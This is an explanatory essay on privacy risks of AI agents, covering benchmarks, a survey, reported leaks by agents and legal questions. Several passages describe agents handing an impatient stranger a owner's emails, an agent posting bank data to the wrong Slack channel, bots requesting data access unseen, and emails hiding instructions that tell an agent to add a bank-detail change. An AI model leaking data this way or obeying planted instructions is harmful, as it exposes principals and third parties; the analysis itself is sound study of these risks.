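The five parameters make the theory fairly easy to turn into a test. A researcher writes down a flow that breaks a norm, expands it into a short story, and gives an agent the private details along with an ordinary task, such as writing to a friend. The researcher then checks whether the details appear in what the agent sends. PrivacyLens, an early benchmark of this kind, has more than five hundred scenarios about communication between people. In one, a person tells a mutual friend about a domestic violence survivor's new daily routine.

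Including an action in the test matters because a model can answer correctly when asked whether it should share a survivor's routine, yet still put the routine in a message while doing another task. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on both answers and actions, including a test of how well six models reasoned about privacy, in which the models leaked information in many situations.

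Models from 2026 still differ widely in how often they leak confidential information. In Liu's negotiation test, described in the section on loyalty, some rarely revealed the principal's secret limit and others did so in most scenarios. Even an agent that leaks something in only 1% of its messages will leak about twice a month if it sends six messages a day.

A test that counts only leaks is flawed because an agent that sends nothing gets a perfect score. In an invented example, one agent finishes 90 of 100 tasks and leaks in 18 of them, while a more guarded agent finishes 40 and leaks in 10. The guarded agent does better on this test because it leaks in 10% of all tasks rather than 18%, but it leaks in 25% of the tasks it finishes, compared with 20% for the other agent. It also leaves its principal with 60 tasks to do or delegate elsewhere.

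In Liu's test, the loyalty rules that reduced one small model's breaches also made the principal lose more than half her deals. Some of those deals may have been bad, but a principal who loses that many will probably switch the rules off.

Part of this trade-off is unavoidable because some tasks require disclosure. A leave office, for example, can't approve medical leave without a stated reason. In other tasks, disclosure adds nothing, and the agent includes the information only because it was in the input and seemed relevant. A good benchmark would mark which facts each task needs and count only other disclosures as leaks, but people disagree about which facts those are.

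### What people accept from an agent

Guo and colleagues measured that disagreement and tested whether people judge a disclosure differently when an AI agent makes it. They took 60 scenarios from PrivacyLens, all of which describe information flows that break a norm. The sender shares their own information in 20 of the scenarios and someone else's in the other 40. A language model wrote nine versions of each message, one for each combination of three levels of detail and three levels of identifiability.

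In the scenario about the survivor, the least revealing version was "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." The most revealing one called her Emily and named the park where she jogs and the organisation whose meeting she had attended. The versions in between included either her name or these details, but not both.

The 169 participants, all adults in the United States, each judged about ten scenarios from a single position, as the sender, the recipient or the subject. Half of the groups read that a person was sending the message, and half read that the sender's AI agent was sending it automatically. Participants answered yes or no to whether they would feel comfortable with each version. This produced 1,650 sets of nine answers.

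An agent's involvement didn't make people stricter across the board. It made them more sensitive to names and other identifying details, whether the information was the sender's or someone else's. A comparison of the individual versions shows where acceptance moved, in percentage points:

| Who judged | Whose information | Version of the message | Change when an agent sent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The sender's | Fully identifiable, any level of detail | −28 to −30 |
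| Recipient | Someone else's | Fully identifiable, any level of detail | −13 to −15 |
| Recipient | Someone else's | Not identifiable, moderately detailed | +16 |
| Recipient | Someone else's | Not identifiable, very detailed | +14 |
| Sender | Their own | Fully identifiable, general or moderately detailed | −24 |
| Sender | Someone else's | Any | No significant change |
| Subject | Their own, shared by another | Any | No significant change |

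The largest drops in comfort came from recipients, who had not chosen the agent and had none of their own information exposed. Perhaps they see a friend's news about himself as a data transfer rather than a confidence when his software writes it. The increases are harder to explain. Recipients were more comfortable with a detailed story about an unnamed person when an agent told it, possibly because it felt less like gossip.

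The result for subjects is most relevant to people like Tom's mother. Subjects objected to identifying details about as strongly as senders did, but whether a person or an agent had sent the message made no clear difference to them. That makes sense for someone whose illness is now common knowledge. It could also reflect the size of the study, because each combination of position and sender had only about 28 people, so a modest difference would be hard to detect.

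The small number of participants also weakens the table as a whole. Each comparison averages over 20 or 40 scenarios, but the answers all come from the same few dozen people, so several unusually strict people in one group could shift the results for many scenarios at once. The greater sensitivity to identifying details also appeared in the study's main statistical models, which allowed for differences between participants, so that finding is more reliable than any single figure. All the messages were hypothetical.

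Participants disagreed a great deal. Two participants who judged the same scenario from the same position, with the same kind of sender, gave matching answers on 59% of the versions, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. In 72% of the sets, the participant accepted some versions and rejected others, and in only 13% the participant rejected all nine. A benchmark that counted any mention of the subject as a leak would be stricter than most of these participants, although the mildest versions reveal so little that accepting them is only a small concession.

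The practical lesson for an agent's designer is to remove identifying details before trimming anything else. When the message was about someone else, participants accepted roughly 70% of the versions with no identifying details, but only around 15% to 25% of those with a name, depending on how much privacy they generally wanted. But removing these details helps a personal agent less than a hospital that publishes statistics. If Ana's agent writes to her sister that "a friend" can't do Fridays because of his mother's dialysis, her sister will know it is Tom.

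Guo and colleagues also doubt that an agent can work out the right boundary from a profile of its user, because the same participant's answers changed from one scenario to the next. They think the user shouldn't be the only one to decide where that boundary lies, at least when the information belongs to somebody else and the stakes are high.

### Misjudging the person who asks

The survey participants knew who would receive each message, but the agents in *Agents of Chaos* often got that wrong. Another of the researchers complained to Ash about missing emails and turned down every fix it offered. He then accused Ash of breaching his privacy, and it apologised. He said that time was running out and that it would be quicker to filter a list, and asked for a table of every email since the day before, with sender and subject. Ash sent him 124 records, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked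 for the contents, it also sent the text of nine unrelated emails.

In terms of contextual integrity, Ash gave the table to the wrong recipient. Its owner could have asked for the same table without any problem. Ash had no good way of checking who was entitled to what, and a plausible, impatient person with a precise request was able to get the table from it. Li and Shi traced failures in bargaining to the same tendency to help whoever the model is talking to.

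Shapira and colleagues tested a second agent, Jarvis, by planting a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details in its fictional owner's email. Jarvis refused a stranger's direct request for the Social Security number, but when asked for the full email, it sent everything unredacted. During the preparations, an agent had also declined to put certain sensitive facts into an email, so the researchers had to send them by hand. Jarvis evidently had a rule about Social Security numbers but applied it only when a request named one. Ana's agent would make the same mistake if it attached the surgeon's whole letter to her form.

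These agents were early and badly configured. They ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5, with no restrictions on their tools. The researchers wanted to learn which failures could happen and did not estimate how often they do. They also recorded unsuccessful attempts to cause failures. One agent treated a stranger's request to arrange a meeting with its owner as suspicious and refused, but it disclosed the owner's private email address in the process.

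### The wrong channel

*Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) describes a "CFO" agent that Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up in Grok Bot to write a monthly report on his own bank accounts. The agent could read the accounts but not change anything in them, and nobody tried to trick it. Its reports were meant for Mac alone, in a chat he shared with his agents called "My Personal Exec Team".

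*Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Mac's agent mistakenly posted its first report on his personal finances to "Exec-team", a channel in his company's Slack. The post appeared under Mac's name and showed his colleagues his balance, his savings and his biggest expenses that month, including card repayments and the drains for a home gym he was building in a barn. His head of product wrote to him that he had probably meant to post the company's balance. When Mac confronted the agent, it replied "That's on me" and went to delete the report.

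The agent sent the information to the wrong place because it matched the name of one destination to another, much as people misdirect an email when their email program completes the wrong address. The sender, the subject and the type of information were all as Mac intended, and he had stated the terms plainly.

The finance agent could post in the company Slack because Mac had connected Slack to another of his agents, and his agents shared their connections. An agent meant only to read bank accounts could therefore also write to his colleagues. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) likewise links the leak to the agents' shared cloud computer. SpaceXAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), presents the shared computer as an advantage because jobs continue when the user steps away.

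Read-only access to the bank protected Mac's money but not his privacy. To leak something, an agent needs permission to read it in one place and write in another. Mac had granted these permissions on different occasions for different reasons, and he probably never saw them side by side. An approval card might not have prevented the leak, since "Post monthly report to Exec-team?" looks right to someone who has a group called Exec Team. He later disconnected everything, including his calendars and payments.

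### Links that anyone could find

Muse exposed shared chats even though the agent made no mistake about whom to tell. When users chose to share a conversation, Muse produced a link for them to send. The security firm Claroc found more than 6,800 of these conversations without guessing any links, according to KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026).

Each link to a shared chat began with a host name, the part of a web address that identifies the computer. Meta built this name from the chat's title and a random identifier. When someone opens a link, the browser has to look up the host name, and commercial archives collect many of these lookups so that security staff can trace attacks. Anyone who searched such an archive for Muse's domain got a list of shared chats that somebody had opened, with their titles. The identifier was too long to guess, but as Claroc put it, "a hostname is not a secret". If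 Meta had put the identifier after the host name, the lookup wouldn't have contained it.

The chats included a loan application, an internal revenue analysis and a staff holiday calendar with names. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) also lists bank transactions and details of people's income. Meta switched the sharing feature off. The 6,800 figure is the number of conversations that outsiders could have found, not the number that anyone other than Claroc read.

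This was a security error in the provider's design, and it changed the recipient from anyone who was given the link to anyone who searched the archive. Better judgment in the model would not have prevented it. The titles made it worse, because Muse writes them itself. Claroc gives the invented example of a chat about the budget for a home sale. A stranger could learn something from its title even if the page was gone.

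The holiday calendar also shows how a principal's choice can expose other people. One employee decided to share a chat, which revealed the names of the whole staff.

### Instructions hidden in incoming text

An agent can also leak information because somebody planted a command in the material it reads. A language model receives its principal's request and the text of an incoming email in the same input, and it can't always identify which to follow. An attacker can therefore hide instructions for the agent in an email that looks ordinary to a person. Heaton cites research by the security firm Barracuda on such phishing emails. One contained an instruction for a summarising assistant to add a fake task, to change a supplier's bank details, to its user's list.

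That example targets money, but an instruction to forward documents would work the same way. Unlike the attack on Ash, this one doesn't require a conversation. Ana's agent may read the email while looking for something else, and Ana may never open it.

Developers train models to ignore instructions hidden in outside text, which helps, but an agent reads so much of this text that even rare failures matter. It is safer to assume that the agent will sometimes follow a hidden instruction, and to limit what it could then disclose.

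### Defences and what they cost

The most direct way to limit disclosure is to separate data by task. If Mac's finance agent had run with its own connections, only to his bank and a single private channel, it could not have reached the company Slack. Separation also reduces the harm hidden instructions can do, because an agent that reads mail from strangers can't pass on bank details it has never seen.

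The drawback is that many errands cross these boundaries. Moving Ana's dinner requires her calendar, her mail and a way to write to Tom, so an agent confined to any one of these can't do it. The principal could let separate agents pass messages to one another, but the messages would then carry the facts across the boundaries. She also has to decide in advance where the boundaries go, which is tedious, and few people will do it carefully.

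A related idea is minimal access, where the agent gets only the permissions a task needs and loses them when the task is done. This has benefits beyond confidentiality, since blocking access to the financial part of a profile also nearly stopped agents from recommending more expensive flights to richer users. But an agent that has less information makes worse guesses. If it could see only Thursday's calendar, it would propose Friday to Tom, who can't meet on Fridays.

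Access tends to be wider than anyone chose. Heaton points out that Microsoft 365 by default lets an employee give an app access to their own mailbox with one click. He suggests letting staff approve low-risk requests from verified companies and sending all other requests to a named person. He advises against a total ban, because people would forward their work mail to personal accounts, which is worse.

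Heaton also describes a November test by NewCore, which sells a product for controlling agents' access. Over five days, two Grok Bots on employees' accounts made 31 requests to read calendars, mail and other work tools while nobody was talking to them. One employee had said no four times when the bot offered a morning check-in. None of the requests appeared in the chat history. The bots got no data because NewCore's product held every request for the owner's approval, and no owner gave it. xAI called these background check-ins a built-in feature and added a setting that lets administrators turn them off. NewCore profits from such findings, but an agent with a standing permission can clearly use it more than the owner sees.

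The last defence is to check each message before the agent sends it. In the simplest version, ordinary software blocks any message to a new recipient that contains something shaped like an account number. This takes little computation and would have caught Jarvis's email. A second model can look for less obvious problems, as Muse's Sentinel and the checks on dots are meant to. To judge Mac's report, the checker would have needed to see the message, its destination and his instruction to report only to him.

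A checking model also has to judge what counts as sensitive. According to Guo and colleagues, earlier research found that language models can match the average person's view of this but struggle with individual differences. Ana might be happy for her team to know about the operation, while a colleague in her position would be mortified. A strict checker will annoy Ana with false alarms, but a lax one will let through information that her colleague wants kept private.

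Ana could review each message herself, but that brings back the work of oversight, and people are not especially good at it. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment in which users who felt positive about AI missed harmful leaks in an agent's drafts, or accepted them because the more detailed draft seemed more useful. A draft may be easier to judge if the agent marks each fact about another person and gives its source. Ana would then see "dialysis, from Tom's email of 14 January" next to the sentence, and would only have to decide whether Tom had meant it for this reader.

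## Consent: the people whose messages the agent reads

When Ana connected her mailbox, she agreed to let an agent read it, but other people wrote many of the messages in it. When Tom wrote to her about his Fridays, he did not know that software might read the line about his mother and keep a note of it. Ana cannot consent to this for Tom, and neither of them can consent for his mother.

Liu, Acs and Biczók (2025), in *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes*, use the term "interdependent privacy" for situations where one person's choice exposes other people's information. They studied video doorbells and home cameras, which film visitors and passers-by as well as their owners. Someone who notices a doorbell camera can cross the street to avoid it, but Tom can't tell from Ana's email address that she has an agent.

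### How an assistant built for one person involves others

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that normally serve one user but ended up involving other people. It identifies 118 cases in which this created a risk, and five roles that the other people had. The last column counts the people or groups in each role, and adds up to 123 because some cases involved more than one person or group.

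| Pathway | Who else is involved | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared use | People who use the same assistant | A family shares an account and its chat history | 56 |
| Contact with others | People the assistant writes to or deals with | An agent negotiates with a buyer | 41 |
| Shared infrastructure | Users with separate accounts on the same systems | Two users' sessions rely on one store of data that doesn't tell them apart | 3 |
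| Information | People who appear in the user's mail or files | An agent reads about a friend's illness | 8 |
| Sensing | People near a microphone or camera | A notetaker records everyone in a meeting | 15 |

Tom's mother is involved only because the agent handles information about her, a kind of involvement that accounts for 8 of the 123. That count reflects what researchers have studied and doesn't measure how often this happens. An agent connected to a mailbox handles information about people like her all day.

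The reported risks range from confusing two speakers to obeying someone with no authority over the agent. Group plans left out some members' wishes, and people who shared an account deleted their chats because others could read them. For non-users, the main risk is that information about them ends up in someone else's assistant. An agent with access to a user's messages, calendar and documents could combine scattered details to draw sensitive conclusions about the people that user knows.

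Of the 118 cases, researchers had built or tested a response in only 32, had proposed one in 70, and had none in 16. Chen and colleagues describe tested consent measures only for cameras and microphones, such as software that filters out bystanders' voices or crops images before uploading them. They describe no tested way for someone who appears in another person's mail to object. About half of the studies were preprints, and about a fifth of the cases rested on argument rather than data.

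### What Muse records about a user's contacts

Meta's Muse agent updates a set of pages every hour about its user and the people in the user's life, according to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), an analysis of the agent's internal instructions. The pages cover people who come up in the chats, messages and emails that Muse has read, including people who don't use Muse. They record how the user and each contact met, what interests they share, what they have argued about, and "tensions and alliances" in their social group.

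WIRED reported similar findings from instructions that the AI safety researcher Karan Joshi had extracted. Tech Times' *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) lists the headings on each page: Facts, History, The relationship, In common, Open Threads and Strengthening. Strengthening is for ways to improve the relationship, such as conversation starters and dates to remember. Muse must work from evidence, and the instructions treat an invented detail as worse than a blank page.

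A page about Tom might record under "Facts" that he doesn't eat meat and drives his mother to dialysis on Fridays. "Open Threads" might include the dinner that Ana keeps moving. Under "The relationship", Muse might add that Tom is usually the one who gives way, which he never wrote and Ana may never have thought.

The instructions are good evidence of what Meta designed Muse to do, but they don't show how much a typical page contains. Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. A spokesperson said that Muse remembers what matters to its user, "including information about others that you choose to share". That description fits a user who tells Muse about a friend's allergy better than it fits one who connects a mailbox. When Ana connected ten years of mail, she didn't choose to share the mention of dialysis in it, which she may have forgotten.

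Information also leaves the user's virtual machine. According to the instructions, Muse agents "teach each other through shared lessons", after removing names and other identifying details. Meta told TIME that it uses these lessons to improve the product and doesn't pass them directly from one user's machine to another's. TIME's example, a lesson about when Muse's nudges are most persuasive, is about users rather than their contacts. If that is typical, the lessons probably expose Tom much less than the page about him does.

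Meta's other answer is that users can tell Muse to forget specific things, which means Ana can ask but Tom can't. Forgetting something doesn't necessarily erase the message in which the user mentioned it, and Muse is instructed not to point that out. Tom's email would also still be in Ana's mailbox, and it is unclear whether a later hourly update would use it to write the same note again.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, criticised Muse four days before TIME's article. In *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, EPIC lawyer Calli Schroeder relayed the suspicion that Muse is mainly another way for Meta to gather personal data. She also warned that the word "agent" wrongly suggests a duty to act in the user's best interest. The suspicion about Meta's motive is hard to test, and the company keeps Muse's data out of its advertising systems.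 The point about duty is stronger, and it applies even more to Tom, because none of the duties in the section on loyalty would extend to him.

People who don't use Muse can still appear in its pages, and Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, reports that they can't opt out. TIME put the number of users at 4 million in early October, or about 1.2% of the American population. If users were spread evenly, someone who corresponds with 50 people would have a 45% chance of knowing at least one user, and someone who corresponds with 150 would have an 83% chance. These figures are rough, partly because some users won't connect their mail. Users also tend to know one another, so Tom may have no friends with Muse or a dozen.

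### The argument from consent

The complaint on Tom's behalf has five steps:

1. By writing to Ana, Tom lets her read his message and use it as he could expect a friend to.
2. An agent that draws conclusions from the message and stores them on a company's computers uses it in a way he had no reason to expect.
3. Using someone's personal information in such a way requires their permission, or some other reason good enough to do without it.
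4. Ana can't give Tom's permission, and nobody has asked him.
5. The agent's use of the message is therefore wrong unless there is such a reason.

The fourth step is hard to deny. The second may become less true as agents spread and people expect them, but knowing about a practice isn't agreeing to it. In *An Assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications*, Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Hoboken and colleagues (2017) advised the European Parliament to make clear that merely contacting someone does not signify consent to having the message analysed. If it did, Tom could withhold his consent only by not writing to his friends.

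People who write to a chief executive assume that an assistant will see the letter, but fewer assume this when they write to a friend. The argument that secretaries have always read other people's mail without asking the correspondents therefore applies better to offices than to personal messages. A good secretary also forgets most of what she reads, works for one boss, and doesn't send copies of her notes to the agency that placed her. But some secretaries keep notes on their boss's contacts, and few people think that a card with Tom's birthday and diet wrongs him, so keeping a note can't be wrong in itself.

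Mail filters are a closer comparison because they are software, and they already scan everything Tom sends. A spam filter only checks whether a message is junk, so details such as his mother's illness are irrelevant to it. Tom also benefits from the filters on his own mailbox. Scanning for another purpose caused much more trouble. Google scanned Gmail messages to choose advertisements until 2017, and some of the people who sued over it had no Gmail account. Filters are therefore a precedent for software reading mail without asking the sender, but not for building a profile from what it reads.

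A third reply is that an email belongs to the person who receives it. Ana may keep Tom's email for life, search it or read it aloud to her sister, and it would be strange if she needed his permission to use a program on her own mailbox. Blind people already rely on software to read their email aloud. If every correspondent had a veto, nobody could use an agent. But owning the email doesn't release Ana from the confidence in which Tom wrote it, and she would wrong him by posting it online. The ownership argument also doesn't cover Tom's mother, who never sent Ana anything.

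These replies justify reading Tom's messages for the errand, because moving a dinner is a good enough reason to read the thread about it, and Tom benefits if the agent knows not to propose a Friday. They are less convincing as a justification for a permanent page about Tom that the agent updates every hour, whether or not Ana needs anything.

### Inference, aggregation, storage and access

An agent can draw conclusions from Tom's email more systematically than a friend who reads it. It might infer from his Friday trips, late replies and two declined holidays that he is his mother's only carer and short of money. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford ethicist quoted by Tech Times, finds inferences worrying whether they are right or wrong. If the agent is right about Tom, it has worked out something he decided not to tell. A wrong inference may lead Ana's agent to start suggesting cheap restaurants without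 Tom ever finding out why.

Messages that are harmless individually can reveal more when read together. Ana read Tom's emails one at a time over ten years and has forgotten most of them, while an agent can read them all in one afternoon. Under contextual integrity, each message followed the norms between two friends, but nobody shared the compiled history. Several of Tom's other friends may also have agents with pages about him. Meta states that it doesn't share data between users' agents, so these pages would be separate, partial files.

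Permanent storage matters because Tom's circumstances will change. His mother may have a transplant, or he may fall out with Ana. Stored pages can also be stolen, and a thief who took Ana's would get her friends' secrets as well as hers. *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family* (Wilkins, 2026) recounts a 404 Media report that Meta's engineers rushed to fix a serious vulnerability just before Muse launched. An anonymous insider told 404 Media that many senior engineers thought a massive breach was inevitable, though this is one person's account.

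The clearest difference between an agent and a secretary is that the agent's provider also has access to the messages. That access can be misused. In a case it settled in 2023 with Ring, Amazon's doorbell company, the Federal Trade Commission found that Ring's employees and contractors could watch customers' videos without consent, and that some had done so for their own purposes. Liu and colleagues point out that the videos also showed neighbours, visitors and delivery workers. Remedies in such cases almost always go to the customers rather than to the other people recorded.

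### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, who handles it on the controller's behalf. The controller has most of the duties towards the people the data is about.

It also exempts an individual's "purely personal or household activity". Ana needs no legal basis for an address book or a diary with gossip about Tom, and she probably needs none for asking an agent to move a dinner. But in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption didn't cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. It also wouldn't cover Ana if she used the agent to run a business.

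The exemption covers individuals but not the provider. According to its preamble, the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that supply the means for household activities. A company can nevertheless argue that it is only a processor. Ring takes this position for its doorbells, which leaves the owner as what Liu and colleagues call an "amateur" controller. If a court accepted that argument for a personal agent, Ana would be an exempt controller and the provider a processor with few duties to Tom, so hardly anyone would have to answer his questions.

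The argument looks weak for an agent like Muse. The company that writes the agent's instructions, not Ana, decided that every friend should have a page with six headings and that the agent should update it hourly. The company therefore seems to decide both why and how the agent uses the data. When it also learns from the data to improve its product, it uses the data for its own purpose. No court has ruled on this.

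If the provider is a controller, it doesn't always need Tom's consent, because it can rely on a legitimate interest that his interests don't outweigh. This resembles the "other reason" in the third step of the consent argument. Health data has stricter rules, so a note about dialysis is much harder to justify than one about a birthday. The provider would normally also have to tell Tom that it had obtained his data from someone else, unless that would take disproportionate effort. Tom could ask to see the data or have it corrected or deleted, and he could object to its use.

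These rights are hard to use. Tom would have to know that Ana has an agent, and the company would have to find the right Tom among the contacts of millions of users. A full copy of the page would also reveal what Ana has said about him in private. The right of access can't override other people's rights, so he might get only part of the page.

The EU's proposed ePrivacy Regulation, which the European Commission abandoned in 2025, was meant to protect the confidentiality of messages, and a stricter law of this kind might have settled some of these questions. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues recommended that companies get consent from both sender and receiver before analysing a message, with protection for people it merely mentions. They suggested a household exception only for processing that a user specifically requested and that didn't disproportionately affect others. Ana's request to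 move dinner would probably have passed this test, but hourly pages that she never asked for would have been unlikely to.

### Recording and interception law in the United States

American law protects Tom better on a call than in an email. The federal Wiretap Act usually allows a call to be recorded if one participant agrees, so Ana could let her agent listen. California and roughly a dozen other states require everyone's consent for at least some private conversations. An AI notetaker, which records, transcribes and summarises meetings, can therefore be legal with one participant's consent in New York but illegal if someone in California joins.

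It also matters whether the notetaker is more like Ana's tape recorder or a stranger listening in, and courts in California have disagreed about this. The same question, whether software is a tool or an outsider, decided the first round of Amazon's case against Perplexity. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge let callers to company helplines sue Google over AI that listened to their calls, because Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes. Under that approach, a provider that can train on recordings is in a weaker position than one that can't, whether or not it does. In August 2025 Justin Brewer, who had no account with the notetaking company Otter.ai, sued it for recording a meeting he attended and using recordings to train its software.

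Consent practices vary, as the law does. Chen and colleagues note that meeting platforms differ in how they notify people and ask for consent. Guidance for wearable AI devices may rely on the wearer to warn everyone nearby, which is hard to do at a party.

Most courts hold that a message can be intercepted only while it is in transit, so an agent that reads Tom's email after it arrives generally doesn't intercept it. A separate federal law on stored messages lets Ana authorise access to mail addressed to her. California might require Tom's permission to record a call in which he mentioned the dialysis, but Ana's permission would probably be enough for the agent to read about it in an email.

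### What regulators said in 2026

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a report on AI agents in January. The ICO (2026) promised to monitor developments throughout the year and work with companies so that they are "clear on what the law requires of them". The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the report is not formal guidance.

The ICO's report does identify the main problems. Personal assistants may gather large amounts of personal information in one place, and it may be hard to tell who the controller is when several companies supply parts of an agent (WiredGov, *New ICO ‘Tech Futures’ report on agentic AI*). The ICO's position is that organisations remain responsible for agents they develop, deploy or integrate (SCL, *ICO issues report on agentic AI*), which makes it harder for a provider to pass all its duties on to Ana. The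 ICO also recognises that an agent's failures may harm third parties as well as its user (ICO, *Data protection and privacy risks*).

Spain's regulator, the AEPD, went further in February with *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a 71-page guide for controllers and processors. The AEPD expects them to work out which companies receive data and in what role, as A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective* explains. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* reports that the regulator also calls for clear rules on what an agent may store, why and for how long, and warns against keeping data "just in case". Keeping a page on every person in a user's life would be hard to reconcile with that guidance.

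Both documents came out before Muse and dots, and they mainly concern organisations that adopt agents. They are less useful for deciding what a company owes to the friends of a private customer.

### Possible remedies

A provider could limit what its agent records about contacts. The agent might keep birthdays, diets and practical arrangements, and leave out health, disputes and guesses about anyone's character. It could also delete notes when they stop being useful, so the note about Tom's Fridays would disappear after the dinner. But the agent would then sometimes have to read his email again, or would propose a Friday. Axios reports that a Muse user can limit a permission to one task or period of time, but an expired permission to read mail doesn't by itself remove notes the agent has already made.

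Tom could also have rights of his own, even where the GDPR doesn't apply. California's privacy law lets residents have information deleted only if the business collected it from them, which may exclude a page that an agent built from Ana's mail. A provider could offer more than the law requires by letting Tom prove that he controls his email address, then telling every agent not to keep notes linked to it. Tom may resent having to give Meta his address to be left alone. This option wouldn't help his mother, whose address appears nowhere in Ana's mail.

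To delete what it has stored about Tom, an agent has to keep track of which notes are about him. Chen and colleagues warn that linking information more carefully to individuals can mean storing more identifying data about them. Short retention periods avoid this because the agent can delete notes by date without recording whom they concern.

Meta has promised encryption for Muse with a key that only the user holds. This would prevent Meta from reading Ana's pages and make a stolen copy useless without her key. But her agent could still create the pages and draw conclusions about Tom. Encryption could even make it harder for Tom to exercise his rights, since Meta couldn't search data it can't read. The agent itself would have to check a list of people who had opted out.

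Processing on the device would go further. If the model and its notes stayed on Ana's phone, the agent would be much closer to a private diary, and the household exemption would fit it far better. But models small enough for a phone are less capable, and the agent may stop working when the battery runs out. Someone who installs OpenClaw on their own computer but connects it to a hosted model still sends that model's provider whatever the agent reads, including Tom's email.

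## Executives: agents that inform, speak for or decide for a boss

Tom could stop writing to Ana if her agent bothered him enough, an option Ana doesn't have with her boss. An executive's agent has much the same parts as Ana's, but most of the people it reads about or talks to work for the executive, who has a say in their pay and can dismiss them.

Executives use agents, or plan to, for three jobs: gathering information, speaking for the executive, and making decisions in the executive's place. The press often confuses these jobs. For instance, the title of Barchart's *Is Mark Zuckerberg Using AI to Replace Himself as CEO?* suggests an agent that could run Meta, but the agent it describes finds answers for him.

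### Gathering information

The Wall Street Journal reported on March 22, 2026 that Zuckerberg was building a "CEO agent". A person familiar with the project told the newspaper that the agent fetched answers he would normally "have to go through layers of people to get" (quoted by Barchart). TechTarget's *What CIOs need to know about Meta's proposed CEO AI agent* calls it an internal prototype and notes that the story relied on a single source. A Reuters investigation in August gave a second account. Northwestern University professors Ottino and Uzzi (2026) draw on that account in *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI*, where they write that Zuckerberg has been using the agent.

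Suppose Meta's CEO wants to know why a product is late. Without the agent, he asks a vice-president, who asks a director, who asks the engineers, and each person shortens the answer on its way back. The agent would search the company's records and write the summary itself. Which records it can reach is not public, but the tools Meta's staff use give some idea. Particle News' *Meta develops CEO AI agent as staff told to work remotely* describes MyClaw, which can retrieve chat logs and files and can message colleagues, and Second Brain, which indexes project documents.

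A chief executive has access to far more information than an engineer. Jack Nelson, the security chief and deputy legal counsel of the software company Ivanti, told TechTarget that a chief executive's inbox may hold privileged legal advice and material under non-disclosure agreements. It probably also holds complaints about named employees and draft lists of people who will lose their jobs. If the executive's agent posted a summary of the inbox in the wrong channel, as Shane Mac's agent did with his bank balance, it would mostly harm staff.

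On an earnings call in January, before the agent became public, Zuckerberg told analysts that AI would "dramatically change the way that we work" in 2026, and described flattening layers of management. It is unclear whether Meta told staff that his agent might read their messages.

### Speaking as the executive

Meta's planned Zuckerberg avatar would tell staff what he thinks. It is separate from the CEO agent, which tells him what his staff know. The Financial Times reported the plan in April, as Burleigh recounts in *CEO of a $25.9 billion bank had his AI clone lead* (2026). Meta was training the avatar on his mannerisms, tone, public statements and views on strategy so that employees could talk to it and get feedback. It was still in development in early May, according to SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals.

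Other executives already use AI doubles at work. The cases below come from Burleigh, HR Grapevine's *Clone wars* and The Star's *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to the AI me*, which carries a New York Times report.

| Executive | What the double does or did | What its audience heard about it |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Allaire, Circle (digital currency) | Answers questions from more than 1,000 employees | They can consult it before they bring something to him |
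| Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber | Takes staff through rehearsals of their presentations | "Dara AI" is practice for the real meeting |
| Sam Sidhu, Customers Bank | Read his prepared remarks to analysts in April 2026 | Nothing for the first 30 minutes |
| David Sandström, Klarna (payments) | Took complaints from his staff by phone | They could vent without sending him angry messages |

Allaire's double has the most freedom, because it writes its own answers. He built it with Claude as a writing assistant and fed it his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. He liked the results enough to open it to the whole company. The double can produce a fluent opinion on a question Allaire has never considered, and employees can't tell it from an opinion he actually holds.

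Sidhu's double only read a script. Half an hour into the call, Sidhu told the analysts that his "AI clone" had delivered his remarks. The stunt was meant to draw attention to the bank's adoption of AI, which includes a multiyear contract with OpenAI. The analysts got the same words they would have got from Sidhu, but they couldn't listen for hesitation in his voice, as some analysts do.

People sometimes decline to use an AI double when they have a choice. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered students meetings with his double but found that "they actually want to meet me". Adam Dorrell, the head of the software company CustomerGauge, trained a double on about two million words to answer questions from potential customers, but it didn't prove popular.

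### Deciding in the executive's place

None of these agents or doubles is known to make decisions for its executive. The CEO agent summarises information and flags anomalies, according to Particle News.

Meta's Project OT, devised by Zuckerberg and his deputies in January 2026, came closer, at least on paper. The Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) describes a company in which small human teams would oversee AI doing much of the daily work of thousands of employees. Agents would also provide analysis to help set daily priorities, according to Shanklin's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (2026). Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* describes "pods" of three to five people, under a single head responsible for 30 to 50 staff. A head with 50 people to follow would probably rely heavily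 on a ready-made list of priorities. The head would still formally decide, but staff might spend the day on whatever the agent had ranked first.

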